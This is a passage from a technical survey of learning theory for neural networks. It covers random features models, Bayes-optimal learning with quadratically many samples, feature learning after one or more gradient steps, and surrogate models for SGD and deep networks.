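- The activation function must be a polynomial, although Wen and colleagues say that Hermite coefficients that decay fast enough would do. Its linear coefficient must shrink slowly as $d$ grows, a technical condition that still leaves the linear part learnable.
- The training loss must be convex and smooth with bounded derivatives. This includes logistic loss and, with minor changes to the proof, squared loss, but not hinge loss.
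- For classification, the labels must contain some noise.
- The test-error theorem also needs a smooth test loss and some curvature in the training loss, which logistic loss has only after a small modification. It further assumes that the conditional model's training objective responds smoothly to a small perturbation.

ReLU features and hinge loss, used in the first experiment, are therefore outside the theorems.

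The conditional model is still simple enough to solve, and its predictions differ visibly from the Gaussian ones. In one classification experiment with $d = 50$ and 1,125 samples, Wen and colleagues varied the number of features and recorded how often, over 60 trials, a readout could classify every training sample correctly. Unlike the Gaussian model, the conditional model predicted the boundary between success and failure. For purely random labels, perfect classification became possible once there were half as many features as samples.

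Another experiment used $d = 30$ and 2,250 samples. The label was the sign of $H_2$ along one direction, so two parallel planes separated the true classes. The fitted classifier was quadratic, and the conditional model predicted how often the classifier output each class along a line crossing both planes. A random features classifier in the proportional regime is effectively linear, so it could not separate these classes.

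Wen and colleagues left the complete error formulas, and the extension to sample sizes of order $d^3$ and above, to two companion papers. At those sample sizes, one must also condition on some of the label's higher-degree variables.

### Optimal learning with order $d^2$ samples

A random features model needs on the order of $d^j$ samples to learn the degree-$j$ part of the target, because its hidden weights are fixed. A method that infers the target's hidden weights learns all degrees together. For a target with $d = 1000$ inputs and 1000 hidden units, this method has to determine about a million weights, whereas a kernel needs on the order of 167 million samples to learn the cubic part alone.

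*Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* proves that even an optimal method gains nothing from this while $n$ stays well below $d^{3/2}$. For $n$ of order $d^2$, *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gave the first closed formula for the Bayes-optimal error. The formula covers networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function. In this case, the output depends on the weights only through a single $d \times d$ matrix. Different hidden weights can give the same matrix, so one cannot identify the individual units from the data.

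Other activation functions remove this ambiguity. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues found a sudden transition as $n/d^2$ increases, reported in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025). Below the transition, an optimal learner recovers only certain nonlinear combinations of the target's weights. Its error falls slowly with more data and does not depend on the distribution of those weights. Above the transition, its hidden units align with those of the target, which physicists call specialisation, and the error falls faster.

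Later that year, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues extended the theory to several hidden layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) and found that deeper targets are harder to learn. As the amount of data grows, the first layers specialise before the later ones, and the units within a layer do not all specialise at once.

They also compared an optimally trained network with a random features model, at $d = 150$ and with 75 hidden units in the target. The random features model had 33,750 features, about three times the network's 11,325 weights, and they tuned its penalty by cross-validation. It still had a higher error than the network, as did an optimally regularised kernel.

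These results describe what is possible in principle. To measure the optimal error, Barbier and colleagues started their sampling algorithm close to the target's weights, which a real learner does not know. Ordinary training can get stuck at worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. Whether this happens depends on the target, particularly on whether its readout weights take only discrete values.

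The readout weights also determine how many samples are necessary. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) studied targets with one hidden layer in which some units matter more than others. Let $v_i$ be the readout weight of unit $i$, with $\sum_i v_i^2 = 1$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the optimal error, not counting label noise. An optimal method can learn the unit if

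$$\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\tau^2+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation function. If all $k$ units have equal weight, $v_i^2 = 1/k$, and they become learnable together at $n$ of order $kd$. If the weights differ, the most important units become learnable first, with far fewer samples.

The error is then proportional to $k_c d/n$, where $k_c$ is the number of learnable units. For example, when $v_i$ falls as $1/i$, quadrupling the number of samples doubles the number of learnable units and halves the error. Once all units are learnable, the error is proportional to $1/n$.

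Nguyen and Barbier derived this heuristically for activation functions without a degree-2 part, and it agreed with their simulations. They also trained networks with Adam at $d = 200$ on a target with 100 units. With 40,000 samples, a network narrower than the target had a lower test error than one as wide as the target, because the wider network overfitted along directions that the data could not determine. Networks with widths near $k_c$ followed the optimal scaling up to a small gap.

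## Networks whose hidden layers have been trained

Training makes the hidden weights depend on the data, so they are no longer a random draw, but part of the method still applies. The ridge formula holds for any fixed feature map that meets its conditions, and the trained hidden layers are a fixed feature map with respect to new samples. The formula therefore still works if we freeze these layers, refit the readout on samples that were not used to train them, and know the covariances.

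We can try to compute the covariances by putting the trained weights into the recursion, but this isn't justified in general, because the derivation relies on the weight rows being nearly orthogonal. We can also skip the recursion and estimate the covariances from data. Schröder and colleagues tried both in their 2024 paper.

### Trained weights in the recursion

In the first experiment, the inputs were Gaussian, with mean and variance matched to the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The labels came from a random network with one hidden layer of 800 tanh units. The learner had two hidden ReLU layers with 800 and 700 units. Schröder and colleagues trained all its layers with Adam, then refitted the readout by ridge regression with a tuned penalty. The recursion predicted the resulting learning curve well. After enough training, the refitted network had a lower test error than ridge regression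 on the raw inputs at every sample size they tried.

The paper describes the training in three different ways. The main text gives 3,000 epochs on 1,400 samples, using all of them at each step. The figure caption gives 120 epochs in batches of 128, and the appendix gives 50 epochs in batches of 128 on 40,000 samples. The difference matters because, according to the appendix, the linearised prediction was excellent for the random network but got worse during training. Schröder and colleagues suspect that the weight matrices developed outlying eigenvalues, which the recursion does not allow. The run in the appendix takes more than 15,000 gradient steps, compared with 3,000 in the main text, so its weights may have moved further.

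The trained features' advantage over plain ridge regression probably comes from additional data. The hidden layers were trained on samples that the plain ridge fit does not use, and for a random target like this one, ridge regression is close to the best possible method when all methods have the same data.

### How an effectively linear feature map can help

If the recursion correctly describes the trained features, they are again equivalent to a linear map plus Gaussian noise, $A_L x + \zeta$. Such features cannot represent anything nonlinear, but they can lower the test error by changing how strongly ridge regression shrinks each direction.

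Let $C$ be the covariance of $\zeta$. For a fixed readout $\theta$, averaging the ridge objective over the noise gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i - \frac{\theta^\top A_L x_i}{\sqrt k}\right)^2 + \theta^\top\left(\lambda I + \frac nk\, C\right)\theta .$$

The noise covariance acts as a second penalty, larger in directions with more noise. An input direction that $A_L$ amplifies strongly relative to the noise needs only small readout weights, so it incurs little penalty. Schröder and colleagues express the same idea in rescaled coordinates, where the noise is isotropic and the explicit penalty depends on the direction.

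In a network with independent random weights, neither $A_L$ nor $C$ has any relation to the target. Training can adapt both to it, because both depend on the weights.

For example, with isotropic inputs, a one-layer sign target and $n = d$, the best ordinary ridge penalty gives a test error of 0.70. If we know that 90% of the variance of the target's linear part lies in a particular half of the input directions, a penalty nine times as large on the other half lowers the test error to 0.62.

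### Covariances estimated from MNIST

The second experiment used the real MNIST images, with label 1 for even digits and $-1$ for odd ones. Schröder and colleagues split the data into four parts:

- 25% for training all layers of the network with Adam, over 120 epochs in batches of 128
- 25% for refitting the readout
- 40% for estimating the covariances
- 10% for measuring the test error

The network had two hidden ReLU layers of 2,352 units each. The ridge formula also applies to real labels, which have no target network, because it uses only the covariance of the features, the covariances between features and labels, and the variance of the labels.

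The predictions closely matched the measured test errors for several penalties and at every stage of training. The peak in the learning curve moved to much smaller sample sizes as training went on. We would expect this shift from the ridge formula if training concentrates the variance of the features in fewer directions.

With the penalty tuned for each sample size, the refitted network got worse early in training and then became much better than the random network. Even the random features outperformed linear regression on the raw pixels. This suggests that the random features capture nonlinear structure in the images. The recursion would treat this structure as noise, but estimated covariances include it automatically.

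Loureiro and colleagues reported similar agreement for trained networks in 2021. The evidence is good for squared loss, but predicting a learning curve this way takes a lot of labelled data. Estimating the covariances took 27,805 labelled images, more than were available for refitting the readout. Even this is only about twelve images per feature. If the true covariance were the identity, the eigenvalues of such an estimate would range from 0.50 to 1.67. The estimate was evidently good enough here, but it might not be for features whose variance is spread more evenly.

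### Rainbow networks

The recursion for structured weights would apply more widely if trained weights behaved like random ones with the right covariance. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* by resampling trained networks. They treated the weight rows of each layer as independent draws from a distribution determined by training. In a Gaussian rainbow network, the covariance matrix alone specifies this distribution.

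When we resample a network, the new layers have to fit together, so we cannot draw each layer's weights separately. Guth and colleagues observed that two wide networks trained from different starting points have nearly the same activations up to a rotation. The weights of the next layer are rotated in the same way. We therefore draw the first layer, find the rotation that best aligns its activations with the original network's, and apply this rotation to the covariance of the next layer's weights before drawing them. The new network keeps the weight covariances and the alignment between layers, but none of the individual weights.

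Guth and colleagues found that learned scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, had approximately Gaussian weights. These networks use fixed wavelet filters to process spatial patterns and learn only how to combine channels. Sufficiently wide resampled networks classified images about as accurately as the originals. Guth and colleagues also found that training changed the covariances of the weights but left the underlying random draw almost unchanged.

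"A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes" describes the Gaussian rainbow model as too restrictive for trained networks in general. The model can approximately hold for architectures that build in prior knowledge and so limit what the weights must learn. The broader rainbow model allows other weight distributions, but then the weight covariances no longer determine the network.

The linearised covariance may be wrong even where the Gaussian version holds. Guth and colleagues found that trained weights typically have low-rank covariances. If the rows of a weight matrix vary equally in only 20 directions, two rows typically have a correlation of about 0.22, however wide the layer is. The quadratic and cubic terms that the recursion drops are then not negligible.

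### One gradient step

A single gradient step is simple enough to show exactly where the linear description stops working. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network with one hidden layer, isotropic Gaussian inputs and width $k$ proportional to $d$ and $n$. The hidden weights take one gradient step with the readout fixed at its random initial value, and then ridge regression on fresh samples fits a new readout.

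Let $v_j$ be the weight row of unit $j$, scaled to length about 1, and let the initial readout weights $a_j$ be independent with variance $1/k$. The initial output of the network is negligible, so the step is approximately

$$v_j \;\leftarrow\; v_j + \eta\, a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(v_j^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

The slope $\sigma'(v_j^\top x_i)$ varies between samples around its average $\kappa_1$. Replacing it by this average changes the gradient matrix only by a relative amount of about $1/\sqrt n$ in operator norm. What remains is

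$$v_j \;\leftarrow\; v_j + \eta\,\kappa_1 a_j\, g, \qquad g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i .$$

Every unit moves along the same vector $g$, so the step adds a rank-one matrix, called a spike. The vector $g$ is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. For the target $\tanh(u^\top x)$, where $u$ is a unit vector, the correlation between $g$ and $u$ is 0.69 at $n = d$ and 0.89 at $n = 4d$.

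**Small steps.** If $\eta$ stays of order 1 as the network grows, the spike produces an isolated singular value of the weight matrix once

$$\eta\,\kappa_1\lVert g\rVert > \left(\frac kd\right)^{1/4}.$$

For tanh units, the tanh target and $k = n = d$, this happens at $\eta \approx 1.9$. Gaussian equivalence still holds despite the isolated value. Ba and colleagues proved for odd activation functions that the noisy linear layer $\kappa_1 Vx + \kappa_*\xi$, with the trained weights in $V$, still gives the correct ridge regression error after any fixed number of such steps. Putting trained weights into the linearised formula is therefore justified for one hidden layer and small steps.

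They also proved that one small step lowers the test error whenever the target and the activation function both have a linear part. But the step cannot lower the error below the variance of the target's nonlinear part, and the gain disappears as $k/d$ goes to infinity. In simulations with $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction stayed accurate over 50 steps. They observed that it can fail with longer training.

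**The threshold for nonlinear terms.** After the step, unit $j$ has an additional component of size about $\eta/\sqrt k$ along $g$. Expanding the activation function in this component gives

$$h_j \approx \sigma(v_j^\top x) + \sum_{p\ge1} e_p\,\big(\eta\,\kappa_1 a_j\, g^\top x\big)^p, \qquad e_p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^{(p)}(z)]}{p!},$$

where $v_j$ is the row before the step and $\sigma^{(p)}$ is the $p$-th derivative. For a single unit, the degree-$p$ term is small. But all units depend on the same number $g^\top x$, so their contributions add up. If $\eta = k^s$, the sum of the squared terms over $k$ units is of order

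$$k\left(\frac{\eta^2}{k}\right)^p = k^{\,1-p(1-2s)} .$$

This grows with the network if $s > (p-1)/(2p)$. The quadratic term therefore begins to matter at $s = 1/4$, the cubic term at $1/3$ and the degree-4 term at $3/8$. At $s = 1/4$, each unit's component along $g$ is about $k^{-1/4}$. If the inputs have a strong direction aligned with the label, the linear theory breaks down when the units' correlations with that direction reach the same size.

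Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that these thresholds are correct. When $s$ lies between $(\ell-1)/(2\ell)$ and $\ell/(2\ell+2)$, the feature matrix gains $\ell$ isolated singular values. For ridge regression, replacing the trained features with the untrained ones plus the first $\ell$ terms of the sum does not change the limiting training and test errors. The usual Gaussian equivalence then applies to the untrained part.

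With $\ell = 1$, the network still learns only linear functions, while with $\ell = 2$ it also learns the quadratic part of the target. This requires an activation function with a degree-2 part, which tanh lacks. In practice, the thresholds for $\eta$ are close together. At $k = 1000$, the quadratic term starts to matter when $\eta$ is around 6, and the whole series matters when $\eta$ is around 30.

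When the step is large, with $\eta$ of order $\sqrt k$, each unit's component along $g$ contributes as much to the pre-activation as its other components do, and no finite number of powers is enough. Ba and colleagues showed that ridge regression on the trained features can then outperform every linear predictor. If the activation function and the target are both erf, the test error falls to zero roughly like $d/n$. Their result is an upper bound, which is small only for some combinations of activation function and target.

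Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, found an equivalent model that also predicts the learning curve. (Their step size is of order $d$ because they scale the gradient differently.) Suppose all initial readout weights are equal, so that every unit receives the same spike. Let $x_g$ be the input's component along $g$, scaled to variance 1, and let $r$ be the strength of the spike. Each pre-activation is then an ordinary Gaussian variable shifted by $r x_g$, and we can linearise the activation function separately for each value of the shift:

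$$h \approx \kappa_0(x_g)\,\mathbf 1 + \kappa_1(x_g)\,Vx + \kappa_*(x_g)\,\xi .$$

Here $V$ contains the weights without the spike. With $z$ Gaussian of variance $c$, the coefficients are

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z+rx_g)], \qquad \kappa_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z+rx_g)]}{c}, \qquad \kappa_*^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z+rx_g)^2] - \kappa_0^2 - c\,\kappa_1^2 .$$

For tanh with $c = 1$ and no shift, the coefficients have their usual values of $\kappa_0 = 0$, $\kappa_1 = 0.61$ and $\kappa_*^2 = 0.027$. With a shift of 1, they become 0.55, 0.45 and 0.045. The readout can use these changes to build nonlinear functions of $x_g$, but it remains linear in every other input direction. Wen and colleagues later used the same kind of conditioning for larger sample sizes.

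For tanh units, the tanh target, $k = n = d$ and $\eta = \sqrt k$, the gradient step gives $r = 0.53$ and a correlation of 0.69 between spike and target. It also raises the variance $c$ of the remaining weights to 1.04, because the part of the gradient outside the spike adds to them. Cui and colleagues approximate this part with independent random rows of the right length and ignore its other structure.

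The formula for the test error comes from the replica method, which is not rigorous. In simulations at $d = 2000$, it closely matched the test error of networks that had taken an actual gradient step. When the target was a sine function, these networks reached an error below 0.064, which no linear method can do.

When the initial readout weights are all equal, the learned function of $x_g$ is a combination of only two functions, $\kappa_0(x_g)$ and $x_g\kappa_1(x_g)$, even if the spike is perfectly aligned. If the initial weights take several different values, each additional value adds two more functions.

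The three equivalent models treat progressively more of the spike direction exactly:

| Step size | What becomes Gaussian noise | What the model keeps exact |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | The nonlinear residual of every unit | The trained weight matrix |
| $k^s$ with $0 < s < 1/2$, away from the thresholds | The nonlinear residual of the untrained features | The first $\ell$ powers of $g^\top x$ |
| Order $\sqrt k$ | The residual left at each value of $x_g$ | The input's component $x_g$ and every function of it |

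All three models have a single spike. Yatin Dandi and coauthors had shown that one step with $n$ proportional to $d$ can learn only one direction, even when the target depends on several. Moniri and Hassani, in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026), describe *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) as a further analysis of how one step breaks Gaussian equivalence.

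### A second step

Moniri and Hassani then add a second step. With step sizes $k^{s_1}$ and $k^{s_2}$, both exponents below $1/2$, the weight matrix is close to its initial value plus a matrix of low rank. The number of learned directions is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{s_2}{1/2 - s_1} \right\rfloor .$$

For $s_1 = 0.3$ and $s_2 = 0.45$ this gives two directions, and for $s_1 = s_2 = 0.42$ it gives five. The model keeps the learned directions exact and leaves the initial Gaussian weights unchanged.

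The directions the network can learn depend on whether the second step uses new samples. With new samples, it can still learn only directions in which the target has a linear part. If it reuses the first batch and the step sizes are suitable, it can also learn some directions in which the target has no linear part.

The reason is that $g$ contains every training label. For a sample $x_i$ from the first batch, $g^\top x_i$ includes the term $y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2/n$, about $y_i d/n$. After the first step, the slope $\sigma'(v_j^\top x_i)$ therefore depends on $y_i$, and the second gradient contains nonlinear functions of the labels. These functions can have a linear part even if the labels do not. For example, if the target is the third Hermite polynomial of the input's component along one direction, the cube of the label is correlated with that component.

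### Many steps of stochastic gradient descent

Training in practice takes many small steps and updates both layers together. Demir and Doğan (2026) analysed this in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* for a network with one hidden layer, when each step uses one new sample and the number of steps is proportional to $d$. The target depends on a fixed number of input directions. They split each row of hidden weights into a signal part along these directions and the rest, which they call the complement.

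The complement's updates are correlated across units, so it does not stay random, even though it carries no information about the target and its inputs are isotropic. Each update of a unit is proportional to the network's error on the current sample, the unit's readout weight and its slope. The error depends on the input's component along the target directions, which is the same for all units. For a given value of this component, the updates therefore have a common pattern across units, and this pattern builds up over many steps.

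In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ReLU units, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between complement rows reached 63 after training, compared with about 4 at initialisation. Per unit, this eigenvalue amounts to 5.5% of the complement's variance but 40% of the signal's variance. Halving both the input dimension and the width roughly halved the eigenvalue, so its share per unit does not shrink as the network grows.

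The one-layer linearisation cannot become exact for such a network, even when it uses the trained weights, because the signal part alone gives every unit a component of order 1 along the target directions, as one large gradient step does.

Demir and Doğan replace only part of the process by a Gaussian. With the complement rows collected in a matrix $F^\perp$, their surrogate updates it by

$$F^\perp_{t+1} = (I - \Lambda_t)\,F^\perp_t + \zeta_t ,$$

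where $\Lambda_t$ reproduces the average effect of a gradient step and $\zeta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise is isotropic over the inputs, but its covariance across units is that of the actual updates, including the shared pattern. The readout and the signal part keep the original update rule. Demir and Doğan prove that the surrogate and actual training have the same test error throughout, in the limit of large networks.

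The proof requires a bounded activation function whose first three derivatives are also bounded, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. In simulations, the surrogate also followed the test error of ReLU networks. The surrogate is a simpler training process rather than a formula, so predicting a learning curve still requires simulating every step.

The spikes after one gradient step point towards the target and help the network learn it. Spikes in the complement add variance to the predictions, an effect Demir and Doğan call variance inflation. When they kept the complement rows of a ReLU network fixed in their initial directions, the test error was lower than with ordinary training. This is only indirect evidence that the complement spikes are harmful, because fixing the directions also stopped the rows from growing longer.

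With 300 inputs and 300 units, training can be reduced further, to only the readout and a single number for the signal, without making this variant noticeably worse. This cuts the number of trained parameters from 90,300 to 301. The reduced version requires knowledge of the target direction, so it is a diagnostic experiment rather than a usable training method.

### A surrogate for deep networks

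For several hidden layers there is no comparable theorem. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a surrogate that builds the network one layer at a time. Let $z(x)$ be the activations of the previous layer. Each step forms the vector and the matrix

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, z(x_i), \qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, z(x_i)z(x_i)^\top ,$$

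which measure how the label is correlated with the activations and with their products. The surrogate keeps the direction of the vector and the matrix's leading eigenvectors by absolute eigenvalue. It projects the activations onto these directions and discards the rest. A layer with random weights then turns the few remaining numbers into new features, and the procedure starts again. At the end, an ordinary readout is fitted to the last layer.

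The surrogate computes the learned directions from the labels and leaves everything else in the layer random. Rainbow networks with low-rank weight covariances have the same structure, except that their covariances come from an already trained network. Dandi and colleagues motivate the procedure with a limit in which the initial weights are very small and the layers train one after another. They present it as a hypothesis about deep learning more generally.

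The surrogate outperformed layer-by-layer gradient descent at classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles when samples and training steps were few. The linearised recursion would not describe the surrogate's features, because each random layer receives only a few inputs and its units remain strongly correlated at any width.
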